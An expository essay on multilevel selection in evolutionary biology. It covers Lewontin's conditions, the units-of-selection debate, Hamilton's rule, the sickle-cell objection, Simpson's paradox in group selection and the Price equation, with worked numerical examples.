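# Multilevel selection and whether evolutionary explanations carry across levels of organisation

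## What the question is and the concepts it needs

Multilevel selection is natural selection that acts at more than one level of organisation at once. A level of organisation is a tier in the nested arrangement of living things, in which genes sit inside cells, cells inside organisms, organisms inside groups, and groups inside species. In the textbook case, selection acts on organisms. Fast zebras escape predators more often than slow ones, leave more foals and pass on their speed, so the average speed of the population rises. Biologists have proposed that the same process also occurs among genes, cells, groups and species. If they are right, the question is how much selection at one level explains about the levels above and below it.

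A case from a laboratory worm shows why the answer is not obvious. The cells of the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, like those of most animals, contain mitochondria, which supply energy and carry many copies of their own small genome. Gitschlag, Tate and Patel (2020), in *Nutrient status shapes selfish mitochondrial genome dynamics across different levels of selection*, studied worms in which some of those copies lack four protein-coding genes and seven transfer RNA genes. Worms with the deletion respire less, produce fewer offspring and develop more slowly. Yet the share of copies with the deletion rises as a worm grows. Embryos have a smaller share than their parents had, but by adulthood the share is on average larger than it was in the parents.

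The same team separately measured selection between worms by keeping carriers and normal worms on the same food plates for ten generations. The carriers dwindled in all eight replicate populations. In control populations containing only carriers, the deleted copies stayed at about 60 per cent of the mitochondrial DNA. Gitschlag and colleagues propose that the two processes balance, which would explain why the deletion neither takes over nor disappears.

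So selection inside the body explains why the deletion is common in the worms that carry it and, as a side effect, why those worms grow slowly. It doesn't explain anything the worm does well, and it would be wrong to infer that the deletion is good for the worm because selection favoured it among mitochondrial genomes. Dubie, Katju and Bergthorsson (2024), in *Dissecting the sequential evolution of a selfish mitochondrial genome in Caenorhabditis elegans*, describe another deletion, which arose in a line where a single worm founded each generation, leaving little for selection between worms to act on. That deletion reached 90 per cent of the copies within cells while significantly reducing the worms' fitness.

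### Lewontin's three conditions

The geneticist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

1. Variation: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
2. Differences in fitness: the variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Heredity: parents and offspring correlate in what they contribute to future generations.

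While all three conditions hold, the population evolves. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the process.

An organism's fitness is its expected number of offspring, which depends on its chance of surviving to breed and its reproductive success if it does. Heritability is the degree to which differences among parents reappear among their offspring. Fitness can vary without causing evolution if it is not heritable. For example, when individuals with two different variants of a gene have higher fitness than individuals with two copies of either, the population can settle at a stable mixture of the two variants. Some individuals still leave more offspring than others, but fitness is no longer heritable and the mixture does not change.

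None of the three conditions refers to organisms. Lewontin points out that replacing "individual" with "population" gives a description of how one population increases its share of a species at the expense of others. The conditions also don't specify how inheritance works or require a struggle over scarce resources. Two bacterial strains in a surplus of broth undergo selection if one divides faster. Even molecules can meet the conditions. In experiments by Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues, which Lewontin reviews, RNA multiplied in a test tube containing a copying enzyme and chemical building blocks. When the mixture included a substance that slows copying, a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original type every 4.1 minutes. Without the substance, the two doubled equally fast.

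Several levels can meet the conditions at once. House mice carry a block of linked genes on chromosome 17, the *t* haplotype, that makes sperm without it swim poorly. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026) reports that a male with one copy passes it to 90 to 100 per cent of his offspring, instead of the usual half. Mice with two copies die or are sterile, depending on the version. Lewontin adds that because mouse populations are small and one or two males dominate a territory, a local population is sometimes left with only sterile males and dies out, along with its copies of the block. Selection among chromosomes thus favours the *t* haplotype, while selection among mice and among local populations works against it. Presgraves and colleagues report that the share of mice carrying it ranges from zero to about 30 per cent across populations.

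Selection can meet these conditions and still be weak. Lewontin argues that its pace depends on heritability and turnover. Heritability is highest in units that copy themselves without internal reshuffling, such as organelles and gametes. It is lower in sexual organisms, whose offspring mix the genes of two parents, and lower still in populations. Turnover is also slower in populations, which usually form and die out over many individual lifetimes, so selection among them goes through fewer rounds. He concluded that this would usually make selection among populations weak, though he accepted the mouse as a real case of selection at that level.

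A particle is any lower-level unit, and a collective is the higher-level unit that contains it. These terms are relative, so a cell is a collective of genes and a particle of the organism. A collective's "fitness" is ambiguous because it can mean the number of new particles or the number of new collectives it produces. Multilevel theorists label the first case MLS1 and the second MLS2.

Much of the debate concerns altruism, which in biology means a trait that lowers its bearer's fitness and raises the fitness of others, regardless of motive. A sterile worker ant that forages for the queen's young is an altruist in this sense, and selection among individual ants seems at first unable to produce her.

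### What "unit of selection" can mean

Many disputes over the unit of selection began because people used that phrase for different things. The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the word "replicator" for anything of which copies are made, with the gene as the standard example, and called the organism that houses the genes their "vehicle". The philosopher David Hull replaced "vehicle" with "interactor", which he defined as an entity that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, causing some replicators to be copied more than others. The worm's mitochondrial genome is always a replicator. It is also an interactor inside the body, where its copies compete with one another, but on the food plate the interactor is the worm.

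Not everyone thinks selection needs both roles. Okasha observes in *The Units and Levels of Selection* that Lewontin's conditions mention only one kind of entity and seem fully general without the distinction. The two terms are still useful for stating what an author claims.

Elisabeth Lloyd, a philosopher of biology, goes further in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) and separates four questions:

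- What is selected? This asks for the interactor.
- What is copied? This asks for the replicator, or in newer work the "reproducer", a broader term that covers the material passed from parent to offspring and its development.
- What has adaptations as a result?
- What benefits in the long run?

Dawkins answers that genes are what benefit in the long run, because they persist in near-identical copies while organisms die. One can accept that answer and still hold that organisms are what selection acts on and what show adaptations. John Maynard Smith, a leading critic of group selection, agreed with Lloyd that much of the confusion came from different authors using the same terms in different senses, and he doubted that the confusion would end soon.

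The question about adaptations is ambiguous in a further way because "adaptation" has two senses, which Lloyd illustrates with moths and finches. When industry changed the surroundings of peppered moths, selection increased the proportion of dark moths, which already existed. Lloyd calls their dark colour a "selection-product" adaptation. In Darwin's finches, selection accumulated modifications over many generations until beaks had shapes outside the range of the ancestral population, each suited to particular seeds. Lloyd calls the beak an "engineering" adaptation.

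The difference matters for inferences between levels. Lloyd thinks the most common error in interpreting selection models is to assume that an entity on which selection acts must also have engineering adaptations of its own. Groups may differ in fitness as groups, and their make-up may change as a result, without selection having produced any group-level adaptations. Evidence that groups are interactors therefore does not show that they have such adaptations. In the 1960s debates, both defenders and critics of group selection treated the two claims as one.

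### Three inferences between levels

Whether an explanation carries from one level to another depends partly on the kind of property in question. An emergent property, in the modest sense used here, is a property of a whole that depends on how its parts are organised and is not a sum or average of the parts' properties. The division of labour in an insect colony is emergent because the colony would lose it if its members swapped tasks at random. The average running speed of a zebra herd is not emergent, since it stays the same however the zebras are rearranged. As Okasha notes, emergent properties depend on the parts no less than averages do, so anyone who gives them a special causal role needs to argue for it.

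Writers on the subject make three kinds of inference, often without marking which.

An upward inference goes from selection on the parts to a conclusion about the whole. It is usually safe when the conclusion is about the average of a fixed trait. If selection favours fast zebras, for example, the herd gets faster. It is not safe when the conclusion is about the welfare of the whole. Lewontin traces the mistake to confusing relative fitness (how a variant fares against its rivals) with absolute fitness (how many offspring it leaves). Suppose the supply of vegetation limits the size of a herbivore population. Selection will favour any animal that gathers food faster than the others, even if it wastes much of what it takes. In the extreme case, its descendants strip the vegetation and the population dies out, even though every step was ordinary selection for higher individual fitness. Some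 populations do grow larger or more productive as selection proceeds, but this has to be checked case by case.

A downward inference goes from selection on wholes to the properties of their parts. Lewontin's example is the myxoma virus, which killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected when it was first introduced to Australia. In later years, virus taken from the wild was less deadly to laboratory rabbits. Each rabbit holds a population of virus, and the deadliest populations vanish soonest, because the virus cannot survive in a dead host and the mosquitoes that spread it do not bite dead rabbits. Lewontin attributes the virus's mildness to selection among these populations, since he saw no advantage to mildness within a rabbit. Such inferences can fail. In the worm's mitochondria, the deletion persists even though selection among worms opposes it, so the good design of worms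 does not imply that everything inside them serves the worm.

An inference by analogy applies what is true of selection at one level to another. Some biologists treat an ant colony as one large individual and its sterile workers as the counterpart of body cells, which also leave no offspring outside the body. Lewontin objected that workers, unlike the cells of one body, are not genetically identical to the members that reproduce, and that some colonies have several queens. The comparison with a body would hide conflicts that can arise in a colony. The analogy is weaker still for species because, as Okasha points out, the organisms in a species do not divide labour as the parts of cells, organisms and insect colonies do. An argument that works for colonies may therefore not apply to species, even if species meet Lewontin's conditions.

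### History and the main positions

Charles Darwin mostly explained traits by selection among individuals, but in *The Descent of Man* (1871) he suggested that tribes whose members sacrificed themselves for one another would defeat other tribes, and he called this natural selection too. Around 1900, August Weismann proposed that hereditary particles compete inside the developing organism. By the middle of the twentieth century, many ecologists and students of animal behaviour were explaining traits by their benefit to the species. V. C. Wynne-Edwards made the mechanism explicit in 1962, when he argued that groups which restrain their own numbers outlast groups that exhaust their food. Maynard Smith in 1964 and George C. Williams in 1966 replied that selection among groups is too weak to explain such traits, and William Hamilton showed how altruism could spread through benefits to relatives,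 who tend to carry the same genes. Dawkins made the gene-centred view popular in 1976. Group selection had begun to revive in 1975, when David Sloan Wilson published a model in which short-lived groups affect the spread of altruism. He later argued with the philosopher Elliott Sober that biologists had rejected group selection on unrealistic assumptions. From the late 1980s, biologists also asked how cells and many-celled organisms had arisen from units that once lived alone, and this question made selection above the level of the single unit hard to dismiss. Okasha, surveying this history, nevertheless judged that scepticism about group selection was probably still the majority view among evolutionary biologists.

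Four positions dominate the discussion. Williams, and Dawkins in his early work, hold that selection among gene variants explains adaptations at higher levels, so biologists rarely need to appeal to the good of the group. Wilson and Sober hold that selection acts at several levels at once, and that an explanation has to weigh the contribution of each. Pluralists, among them Benjamin Kerr and Peter Godfrey-Smith, hold that in many cases descriptions in terms of individuals and of groups are interchangeable, so the choice between them is a matter of perspective and there is no fact about which level is the true one. The fourth position is that each level needs its own explanation, and that explaining the top level directly from the bottom one is the mistake the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls greedy reductionism.

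## The view that gene selection explains the higher levels

Williams wrote *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) to oppose the habit of explaining traits by what they do for the species. Dawkins, writing about the book, lists examples of such explanations: predators hunt "prudently" to spare their future prey, individuals breed less to avoid overpopulation, and animals die of old age to make room for the young. Williams accepted that a trait might benefit a species or a herd, but denied that the benefit explained the trait. He wanted biologists to look first for explanations at the level of genes and individuals.

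### Williams on benefit and adaptation

Williams thought biologists should use the word "adaptation" only where they needed it. A flying fish would die if it didn't fall back into the water after each leap, but gravity explains the fall without natural selection. Earthworms improve the soil they live in. Selection for worms that digest well explains their guts, so biologists don't need to call the gut an adaptation for improving soil. The better soil is a side effect, and Williams called such side effects fortuitous benefits.

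Williams applied the same test to groups. In a herd of fleet deer, each deer runs fast because fast deer escaped predators and left more young. The herd loses fewer members as a result, but this is only the sum of what its members gained separately. A fleet herd would have an organisation of its own, produced by selection among herds. Some animals might stand guard, for example, while others put themselves at risk to draw predators away. Williams held that biologists should explain a trait at the lowest level that suffices, unless the observations require this kind of group organisation.

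Selection among individuals and selection among groups sometimes predict different traits, so the choice between them is more than a matter of preference. A few males can fertilise many females, so a species adapted for rapid growth should produce mostly females. But most species produce the sexes in about equal numbers, as selection among individuals predicts. Every offspring has one mother and one father, so when females outnumber males, the average male has more offspring than the average female, and parents who produce extra sons have more grandchildren. That advantage disappears only when the numbers are equal. Williams counted equal sex ratios as evidence against group adaptation. He later accepted that selection among groups explains why some insects and mites whose broods mate among themselves produce mostly females.

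Even in 1966, Williams accepted that group selection sometimes happens, as with the *t* haplotype in house mice. His doubts were about what it can build. In a summary by the biologist Jacobus Boomsma, quoted in The Evolution and Medicine Review, group selection can shift gene frequencies under very restricted conditions but never yields lasting group adaptations that individual adaptation would not explain better. David Sloan Wilson, who defends group selection, accepts part of this. *Williams Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts*, published by ProSocial World, which Wilson co-founded, credits Williams with making biologists see that adaptations above the individual need special conditions.

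Parsimony favours the lower-level explanation only if that explanation accounts for the facts, which has to be checked case by case. The geneticist Sewall Wright complained in 1980 that some biologists had concluded without checking that natural selection is almost entirely a matter of genes, because group adaptations seemed rare. Elisabeth Lloyd, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, considers the complaint fair. She adds that Williams and Maynard Smith both came to distinguish selection among groups from group adaptation, though many of their successors have not.

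### Dawkins on what lasts

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976) and *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), Dawkins argues that adaptations exist for the benefit of genes. A gene variant benefits from a trait, in his sense, if the trait leads to more copies of the variant. He reasons that selection builds complicated traits in many small steps, so whatever those traits ultimately benefit must still be there after many steps. An organism dies, and if it reproduces sexually, its combination of genes dies with it, because each offspring mixes half of that combination with half of another parent's. Groups may last longer, but they gain and lose members, merge and split. A gene variant, however, can persist in near-identical copies for thousands of generations.

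Dawkins argued that even a stick insect that reproduces without mating does not copy itself as a gene does. If the insect loses a leg, its daughters still hatch with six, whereas a gene that mutates passes the change on to its copies. He counted a stretch of DNA of any length as a gene in this sense if it stays intact for long enough, so neighbouring stretches that organisms usually pass on together can count as one gene.

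Some critics took Dawkins to mean that selection acts on genes directly, and objected that predators and disease meet only whole organisms. Dawkins accepted this point and held that a gene succeeds through its effects on bodies. He compared genes to rowers whose coach keeps shuffling them among crews and racing the crews against each other. Only boats win races, but over many races a good rower is in the winning boat more often than a poor one. Sexual reproduction similarly shuffles genes among bodies, so a variant's success comes to reflect its average effect across many bodies.

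The argument counts most strongly against the assumption that an animal's behaviour must benefit the animal itself or its relatives. A reed warbler that feeds a cuckoo chick gains no offspring by doing so, and neither do its relatives. On Dawkins's account, the feeding is partly an effect of cuckoo genes, which spread because they produce chicks that other birds feed. Lloyd grants that Dawkins refuted the assumption, but denies that this is evidence against organisms or groups as interactors. She also points out that only copies of genes survive, not the genes themselves. If survival through copies is enough, genes differ from organisms in how accurately their structure is passed on, and the contrast is less absolute than Dawkins's argument suggests.

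### Hamilton's rule

Altruism was the hardest case for anyone who wanted to explain traits without appeal to the good of the group. Hamilton's solution, published in 1964, was a rule for when a gene variant that causes altruism will spread:

rb > c

- c is the cost, the number of offspring the altruist loses by helping.
- b is the benefit, the number of extra offspring the recipient has.
- r is relatedness, which measures how much likelier the recipient is to carry the variant if the helper carries it than if the helper does not. Without inbreeding it is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

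A simple model shows where the rule comes from. Suppose that each individual carries either variant H, which makes it help one partner, or variant N, which does not. H has a frequency of p in the population. If the partners are relatives, there is a chance r that they have inherited the same variant from a common ancestor. Otherwise the partner is like a random member of the population. The partner of an H carrier therefore carries H with probability r + (1 − r)p, and the partner of an N carrier with probability (1 − r)p. If everyone would have w offspring without any helping, the expected numbers are:

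- H carriers: w − c + b[r + (1 − r)p]
- N carriers: w + b(1 − r)p

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves rb − c, so H spreads when rb is greater than c. If helping reduces the helper's offspring by one and increases a full sibling's by three, H carriers have on average half an offspring more than non-carriers. If the partners are half-siblings, H carriers have on average a quarter of an offspring fewer, and H declines.

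The derivation includes nothing about how well any group does. H spreads because its carriers receive help more often than other individuals do. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2009) gives the same reason, that an organism that helps its relatives has a better-than-random chance of helping another altruist. When partners meet at random, r is zero and selection acts against altruism. The rule also explains sterile worker ants. A variant that makes workers forgo reproduction can spread if the young queens they raise also carry it, because queens that carry it still reproduce.

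The frequency p drops out of the subtraction, so the condition is the same whether altruists are rare or common. Michael Wade and Felix Breden showed in 1981, in a genetic model that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, that a selfish mutant that takes help and gives none spreads among altruists only when Hamilton's inequality is reversed. A familiar worry is that such a mutant will destroy any population of altruists, but if altruists could replace the original cheaters, new cheaters cannot replace the altruists as long as costs, benefits and relatedness stay the same.

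Groups can matter under Hamilton's rule because the relatedness term, r, depends on who interacts with whom, and a population divided into groups can keep relatives together. Hamilton later read the rule as the condition for selection among groups to outweigh selection within them, and many theorists now regard kin selection and multilevel selection as equivalent descriptions.

### Genic selection and the gene's-eye view

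"Selection acts on genes" can refer to a process or to a way of describing processes, and Okasha argues that the debate has often confused the two. He reserves the term "genic selection" for a process in which genes inside one organism's genome compete and some leave more copies than others. Examples include transposons, which are stretches of DNA that insert copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome, and the *t* haplotype. Most genes in a body do not compete this way, because they have the same chance of entering a sperm or egg and so gain or lose together.

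The gene's-eye view is a way of describing selection at any level. When fast zebras leave more foals than slow ones, this is selection among organisms, and a biologist can describe it as the spread of gene variants for speed. If groups of altruists outlast groups of selfish individuals, this is selection among groups, and a biologist can describe it as the spread of variants for altruism. Even the self-restraint that Wynne-Edwards attributed to group selection could be described as the spread of some variants, if it evolved that way and had a genetic basis.

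The success of the gene's-eye view is not evidence against group selection. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the approach a valuable aid to thinking but denies that it settles the levels question by itself. In 1982, Dawkins similarly distinguished the argument over groups and organisms, a factual dispute about where selection is most effective, from his own claim about what "unit of selection" ought to mean. Biologists who use selfish-gene reasoning can also accept multilevel selection. In *The selfish ribosome*, for example, Krupovic and Koonin (2026) say that the ideas of Dawkins and Hamilton fit the multilevel framework perfectly.

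Given Okasha's distinction, the fact that genes are the replicators does not rule out selection on groups. Researchers still disagree about how strong selection among groups is in nature, which only measurement can settle. They also disagree about whether a description in terms of genes explains why gene frequencies changed or only records the change.

### The sickle-cell objection

Williams argued that however complicated the interactions among genes, each variant has an average effect on fitness in a given population. Selection can then be represented as favouring variants with higher averages, and some biologists concluded that it was more parsimonious to treat all selection as selection of single genes. In *Artifact, Cause and Genic Selection* (1982), Sober and Lewontin objected that these averages can be artefacts of calculation that play no causal role.

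Their best-known example is sickle-cell anaemia. People with two copies of the S variant of a haemoglobin gene have severe and often fatal anaemia. People with one S and one copy of the usual variant, A, are mostly healthy and have some protection against malaria. Suppose that in a malarial region the fitness of each genotype, measured as its chance of surviving to adulthood relative to AS, is 0.9 for AA, 1.0 for AS and 0.2 for SS.

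While S is rare, nearly every copy of it is in an AS person, so its average fitness is higher than that of A and it spreads. As it spreads, more copies end up in SS people and its average falls. The population settles where the two averages are equal, which happens when S has a frequency of 1/9. With random mating, any copy then has an 8/9 chance of an A partner and a 1/9 chance of an S partner, so the averages are:

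- A: (8/9 × 0.9) + (1/9 × 1.0) = 0.911
- S: (8/9 × 1.0) + (1/9 × 0.2) = 0.911

Going by these averages, there is no selection. Yet malaria and anaemia change the mix of genotypes in every generation:

| Genotype | Fitness | Share at conception | Share among adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.9 | 79.0% | 78.0% |
| AS | 1.0 | 19.8% | 21.7% |
| SS | 0.2 | 1.2% | 0.3% |

Random mating among the adults restores the original proportions at conception, and the same proportions die in the next generation. Sober and Lewontin concluded that selection here acts on genotypes. S raises survival when paired with A and lowers it when paired with another S, so it has no constant effect on survival that selection could favour or oppose.

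The averages are also a poor guide to what happens away from equilibrium. With the same genotype fitnesses, S has an average fitness of 0.992 at a frequency of 1 per cent and 0.76 at 30 per cent. One cannot predict either figure from the other. Calculating them requires the genotype fitnesses, and Lloyd also stresses this dependence in her criticism of gene-level models.

The philosophers Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher defended the gene-level description in *The Return of the Gene* (1988). They argued that the partner variant is part of a gene's environment, just as the climate is, and that the averages hide selection because they combine two environments. S does better than A when the partner is A (1.0 to 0.9), and A does better than S when the partner is S (1.0 to 0.2). At equilibrium, A partners are eight times as common as S partners, but the advantage with an S partner is eight times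 as large, so the two effects cancel out. Described this way, selection acts on the variants in every generation, in opposite directions in the two environments.

This shows that a gene-level description can capture the selection in the sickle-cell case. It also weakens the demand for a constant effect, which many traits of organisms would fail. Dark wings protect a moth on sooty trees and expose it on pale ones, but nobody concludes that selection does not act on moths. The approach still has adherents. *The social gene*, the abstract of a Washington University in St. Louis project on the elements of selection, proposes taking one gene at a time and treating everything else, including all other genes, as part of its environment.

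Critics reply that this is bookkeeping, which records the results of selection without identifying their causes. To find the fitness of S "in an A environment", researchers must find out how AS people fare, and so must study people as interactors. Similarly, a gene-level model of the *t* haplotype in mice must include, as one of the gene's environments, local populations in which every male is sterile. Lewontin discovered the importance of those populations by studying selection among groups. Lloyd concludes that Sterelny and Kitcher's method only renames causes that other biologists have already found at higher levels. ProSocial World (2022) puts the complaint more bluntly: genes survive differentially only insofar as they cause individuals to do so, and calling the genes "replicators" adds nothing new. It also reports that Williams said he wrote his book largely to explain population genetics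 to other biologists, not to propose a radical new theory.

The bookkeeping charge succeeds against Sterelny and Kitcher's stronger claim, that biologists who look for "targets of selection" are looking for things that do not exist. Their method depends on facts about bodies and groups, so it cannot show that bodies and groups play no part. Dawkins never claimed this, since he regarded vehicles as necessary to the process. But the charge does not make the gene-level description false. The S variant causes both the anaemia and the protection against malaria, and a model that lists the variant's environments correctly will predict its frequency correctly. Identifying those environments, however, requires research at the higher levels.

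### What the view still claims

These exchanges leave the gene's-eye view more defensible as a theory of adaptation than as a full account of evolutionary change. Some of its defenders agree. In a 2011 paper quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andy Gardner and John Welch concede that ignoring interactions among genes makes an account of evolution less complete and possibly quite inaccurate, but they maintain that the gene's-eye view still works adequately as a theory of adaptation.

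According to gene selection as a theory of adaptation, selection builds a complex trait only if the trait raises the average success of the gene variants behind it, whatever its other effects on bodies or groups. This helps biologists see where conflicts will arise. Genes that reach the next generation by different routes can benefit from different traits, so a variant can spread while harming its carriers, as the mouse haplotype and the worm's mitochondrial deletion do. Biologists still need the higher levels, because explaining why a variant succeeded means finding out which bodies or groups did better and why. Dawkins himself thought explanations of complex things should go down one level at a time, not straight to the genes.

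The further claim that genes are the ultimate beneficiaries is harder to test. Krupovic and Koonin, for example, recently extended it to the ribosome, the molecular machine that makes proteins in every cell. Protein synthesis takes at least half of the energy of a fast-growing bacterium, and ribosomal RNA makes up about 95 to 98 per cent of the RNA in bacteria and archaea. The usual explanation is that cells with more ribosomes grow faster and outcompete other cells. Krupovic and Koonin propose that cells evolved to multiply ribosomes, which they call the ultimate selfish element. The energy and RNA figures fit both explanations because, as they note, the growth of a cell population is largely the same thing as the multiplication of its ribosomes. Clearer evidence of selfishness would be ribosomes that multiplied at the expense of cells, as the *t* haplotype does at the expense of mice. The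 closest evidence they report is that ribosomal RNA genes occasionally sit on plasmids, small pieces of DNA that can spread between bacteria on their own.

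## The view that selection acts at several levels at once

Lewontin, Sober, David Sloan Wilson, Lloyd, Okasha and the biologists Damuth and Heisler draw a stronger conclusion from the need for research at the higher levels. They hold that selection can act separately at each level, with its own causes, and can push a trait in opposite directions at different levels. The outcome then depends on the balance between these processes, and an explanation that covers only one level is incomplete even when its prediction is correct.

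### Selection in opposite directions

Lewontin describes a clear case of selection at two levels in the fungus *Aspergillus*. A mutation called *red* alters a hereditary particle outside the cell nucleus. In a fungus with both normal and mutant particles, the mutant ones suppress the others and increase. A fungus with only mutant particles dies. Selection therefore favours the mutant among particles but the normal type among fungi, and mixed fungi persist.

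Selection at different levels can also favour the same outcome. Okasha points out that selection among cell lineages inside the body plays a major part in both the immune response and cancer. In the immune response, a foreign substance stimulates the cells that make a matching antibody, and those cells multiply, which helps the organism. Tumour cells also multiply faster than their neighbours, but they crowd out normal cells and harm the organism.

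Known cases probably exaggerate how often levels conflict. In evening primroses, pollen carrying one variant of a gene has an advantage of 2.7 to 1 over pollen carrying another. Lewontin calculated that this advantage, unopposed, would cut the weaker variant to a tenth of its frequency in 2.3 generations. He expected biologists to find selection of this kind mainly where selection on whole organisms, or at some higher level, opposes it, because elsewhere one variant would already have replaced the other.

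Lewontin was also struck by how little direct evidence there was in 1970 for selection on anything other than individuals, despite extensive theory about it. Accordingly, the best-known argument for the view uses arithmetic to show what effects selection at two levels can have.

### A trait that loses in every group and gains overall

Clarke reports in *Adaptation, multilevel selection and organismality* that Sober and Wilson define altruism as a trait that selection between groups favours and selection within groups disfavours. Such a trait need not disappear, even though its bearers do worse than their neighbours in every group, as a small example shows.

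Suppose that there are two groups of ten, with eight altruists in the first and two in the second. Offspring are of the same type as their parent, and an individual's expected number of offspring is:

fitness = 1 − 0.2A + P

- A is 1 for an altruist and 0 for anyone else.
- P is the share of altruists in the individual's group.

An altruist gives up 0.2 offspring and provides an extra 0.1 to each of the ten group members, including itself. It therefore has a net loss of 0.1 offspring, while the other nine members gain 0.9 between them.

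| | First group | Second group | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offspring per altruist | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.48 |
| Offspring per non-altruist | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.32 |
| Altruists among the offspring | 12.8 of 16.4 | 2.0 of 11.6 | 14.8 of 28.0 |
| Altruists' share before | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Altruists' share after | 0.780 | 0.172 | 0.529 |

The altruists' share falls within each group but rises in the population as a whole. Statisticians call it Simpson's paradox when a trend that holds in every part of a population reverses once the parts are pooled, as it can. It happens here because most of the altruists live in the first group, which produces 16.4 offspring, while the second produces only 11.6.

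The reversal is central to the case for multilevel selection because it shows that altruism need not decline just because altruists do worse than their neighbours. Across the whole population, altruists average 1.48 offspring and non-altruists 1.32. Sober and Wilson use the term "averaging fallacy" for ignoring the groups and calling altruism individually advantageous because of this higher average. Altruists spread because most of them live in groups with many other altruists, and those groups are more productive. The higher average does not explain the spread, since anything that spreads has a higher average than its rivals. Sober and Lewontin's argument about the sickle-cell gene had the same form.

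The example depends on altruists being clumped together. The average altruist lives in a group with an altruist share of 0.68, and the average non-altruist in one with a share of 0.32. This difference gives altruists a benefit of 0.36, which exceeds their cost of 0.2. If groups of ten formed at random from a large population, altruism would decline, because the difference would average only 0.1. Altruists would have no more altruistic neighbours than anyone else, and the difference would come only from each altruist being counted in its own group's share. Clumping can arise when relatives live in the same group, and the relatedness term in Hamilton's rule measures it.

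The gain is also temporary if the groups never mix. Under the same fitness rule, the altruists' share rises to about 0.60 over five generations, then falls because non-altruists keep gaining within both groups. For altruism to last, new groups with unequal shares of altruists must keep forming before non-altruists take over the old ones. This is one reason the groups in Wilson's 1975 model are short-lived. Whether real populations regroup this way is an empirical question.

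### The Price equation

The geneticist George Price found a way to measure the two effects on one scale. According to Okasha, Price and Alan Robertson were the first to show that selection changes a trait's average by an amount equal to the covariance between the trait and relative fitness. Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together. Here it is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to have more offspring, negative if they tend to have fewer, and zero if there is no tendency either way.

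To derive the full equation, let z be an individual's trait value, w its number of offspring, and d its offspring's average trait value minus z. E( ) is the average over all parents.

1. The parents' average trait value is E(z).
2. Each parent contributes w offspring with an average value of z + d, so the offspring's average is E[w(z + d)] / E(w).
3. Call the change from the first average to the second Δ. Multiplying it by mean fitness gives E(w)Δ = E(wz) − E(w)E(z) + E(wd).
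4. The covariance of w and z is by definition E(wz) − E(w)E(z), so:

E(w)Δ = Cov(w, z) + E(wd)

The first term on the right is the effect of selection, and the second, the transmission term, is the effect of offspring differing from their parents. In the altruism example, z is 1 for altruists and 0 for others, and d is zero. The average of wz is 14.8/20, or 0.74, and the product of the averages of w and z is 1.4 × 0.5, or 0.70, so the covariance is 0.040. Dividing by the mean fitness of 1.4 gives a change of 0.029, which matches the table.

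So far the groups play no part. To bring them in, apply the equation a second time with groups as the units. Let Z be a group's share of altruists, W the average fitness of its members, and D the change in its share of altruists. For groups of equal size:

E(w)Δ = Cov(W, Z) + E(WD)

Here the averages run over groups. WD is a group's mean fitness multiplied by the change inside it, and the one-level equation already states what that is: the covariance between fitness and trait among the group's own members. Substituting it gives the two-level form:

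E(w)Δ = Cov(W, Z) + E[Cov(w, z) within each group]

The groups' mean fitnesses are 1.64 and 1.16, and their shares of altruists are 0.8 and 0.2. Each group's mean fitness differs from the average by 0.24 and its share of altruists by 0.3, in the same direction, so the covariance between groups is 0.24 × 0.3, or 0.072. Within each group the covariance is −0.032. The sum is 0.040, as before. Selection between groups is a little over twice as strong as selection within them.

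Price produced the two-level form himself. Lehtonen writes in *The Price equation and the unity of social evolution theory* that theorists have also used Price's equation to derive the most general versions of kin selection, so the two approaches share it. Wade (1985), in *Soft Selection, Hard Selection, Kin Selection, and Group Selection*, used the two-level form to compare several models of selection in divided populations.

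The equation follows from the definitions of an average and a covariance, so it holds in any population, whatever the causes. Pigliucci (2010), in *Okasha's evolution and the levels of selection*, stresses that such formulas summarise data and cannot identify causes on their own. The between-group term can be positive merely because some groups happen to contain fitter individuals. A rival method, contextual analysis, is meant to correct this fault. The problem does not arise in the altruism example, because the fitness rule makes each individual's success depend on the make-up of its group.

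### Members produced and daughter groups produced

The example measures a group's fitness by the number of individuals it produces, as MLS1 does, whereas MLS2 measures it by the number of new groups. Damuth and Heisler drew this distinction in 1988 because, they argued, theorists had conflated the two.

| | MLS1 | MLS2 |
|---|---|---|
| A group's fitness | The number of offspring its members produce, in total or per member | The number of daughter groups it produces |
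| What the analysis tracks | How common each type of individual becomes | How common each type of group becomes |

Pigliucci writes that in MLS1 one can think of the group as part of the environment in which individual traits evolve. Wilson's model of altruism is an MLS1 model. In MLS2, the groups themselves are the population, as when biologists ask why some kinds of species split into new species more often than others.

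Results about MLS1 and MLS2 have to be established separately, as the two groups of ten show. Suppose each group's offspring stay together and form a single daughter group. Both groups then have an MLS2 fitness of 1, so there is no MLS2 selection between them, although the between-group term in MLS1 is 0.072. The share of altruists among individuals rises from 0.50 to 0.529, but the average of the two groups' shares falls from 0.50 to 0.476, because the more productive group still counts as only one group. An MLS2 version of the Price equation assigns the whole fall to the transmission term, since each daughter group has a smaller share of altruists than its parent.

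Or suppose that all the offspring leave, mix and settle in new groups. The MLS1 result still holds, but it is no longer clear which new group descends from which old one, and MLS2 cannot begin without parent and daughter groups. Real populations lie between these extremes. *Explanatory goals and explanatory means in multilevel selection theory* notes that any line between groups that reproduce and groups that merely dissolve into a common pool may seem arbitrary. It also distinguishes the change one wants to explain from the kind of group selection that explains it, a distinction the labels often blur. Differences in the number of daughter groups might help to explain why a type of individual has become common, so it is risky to treat MLS1 and MLS2 as entirely separate.

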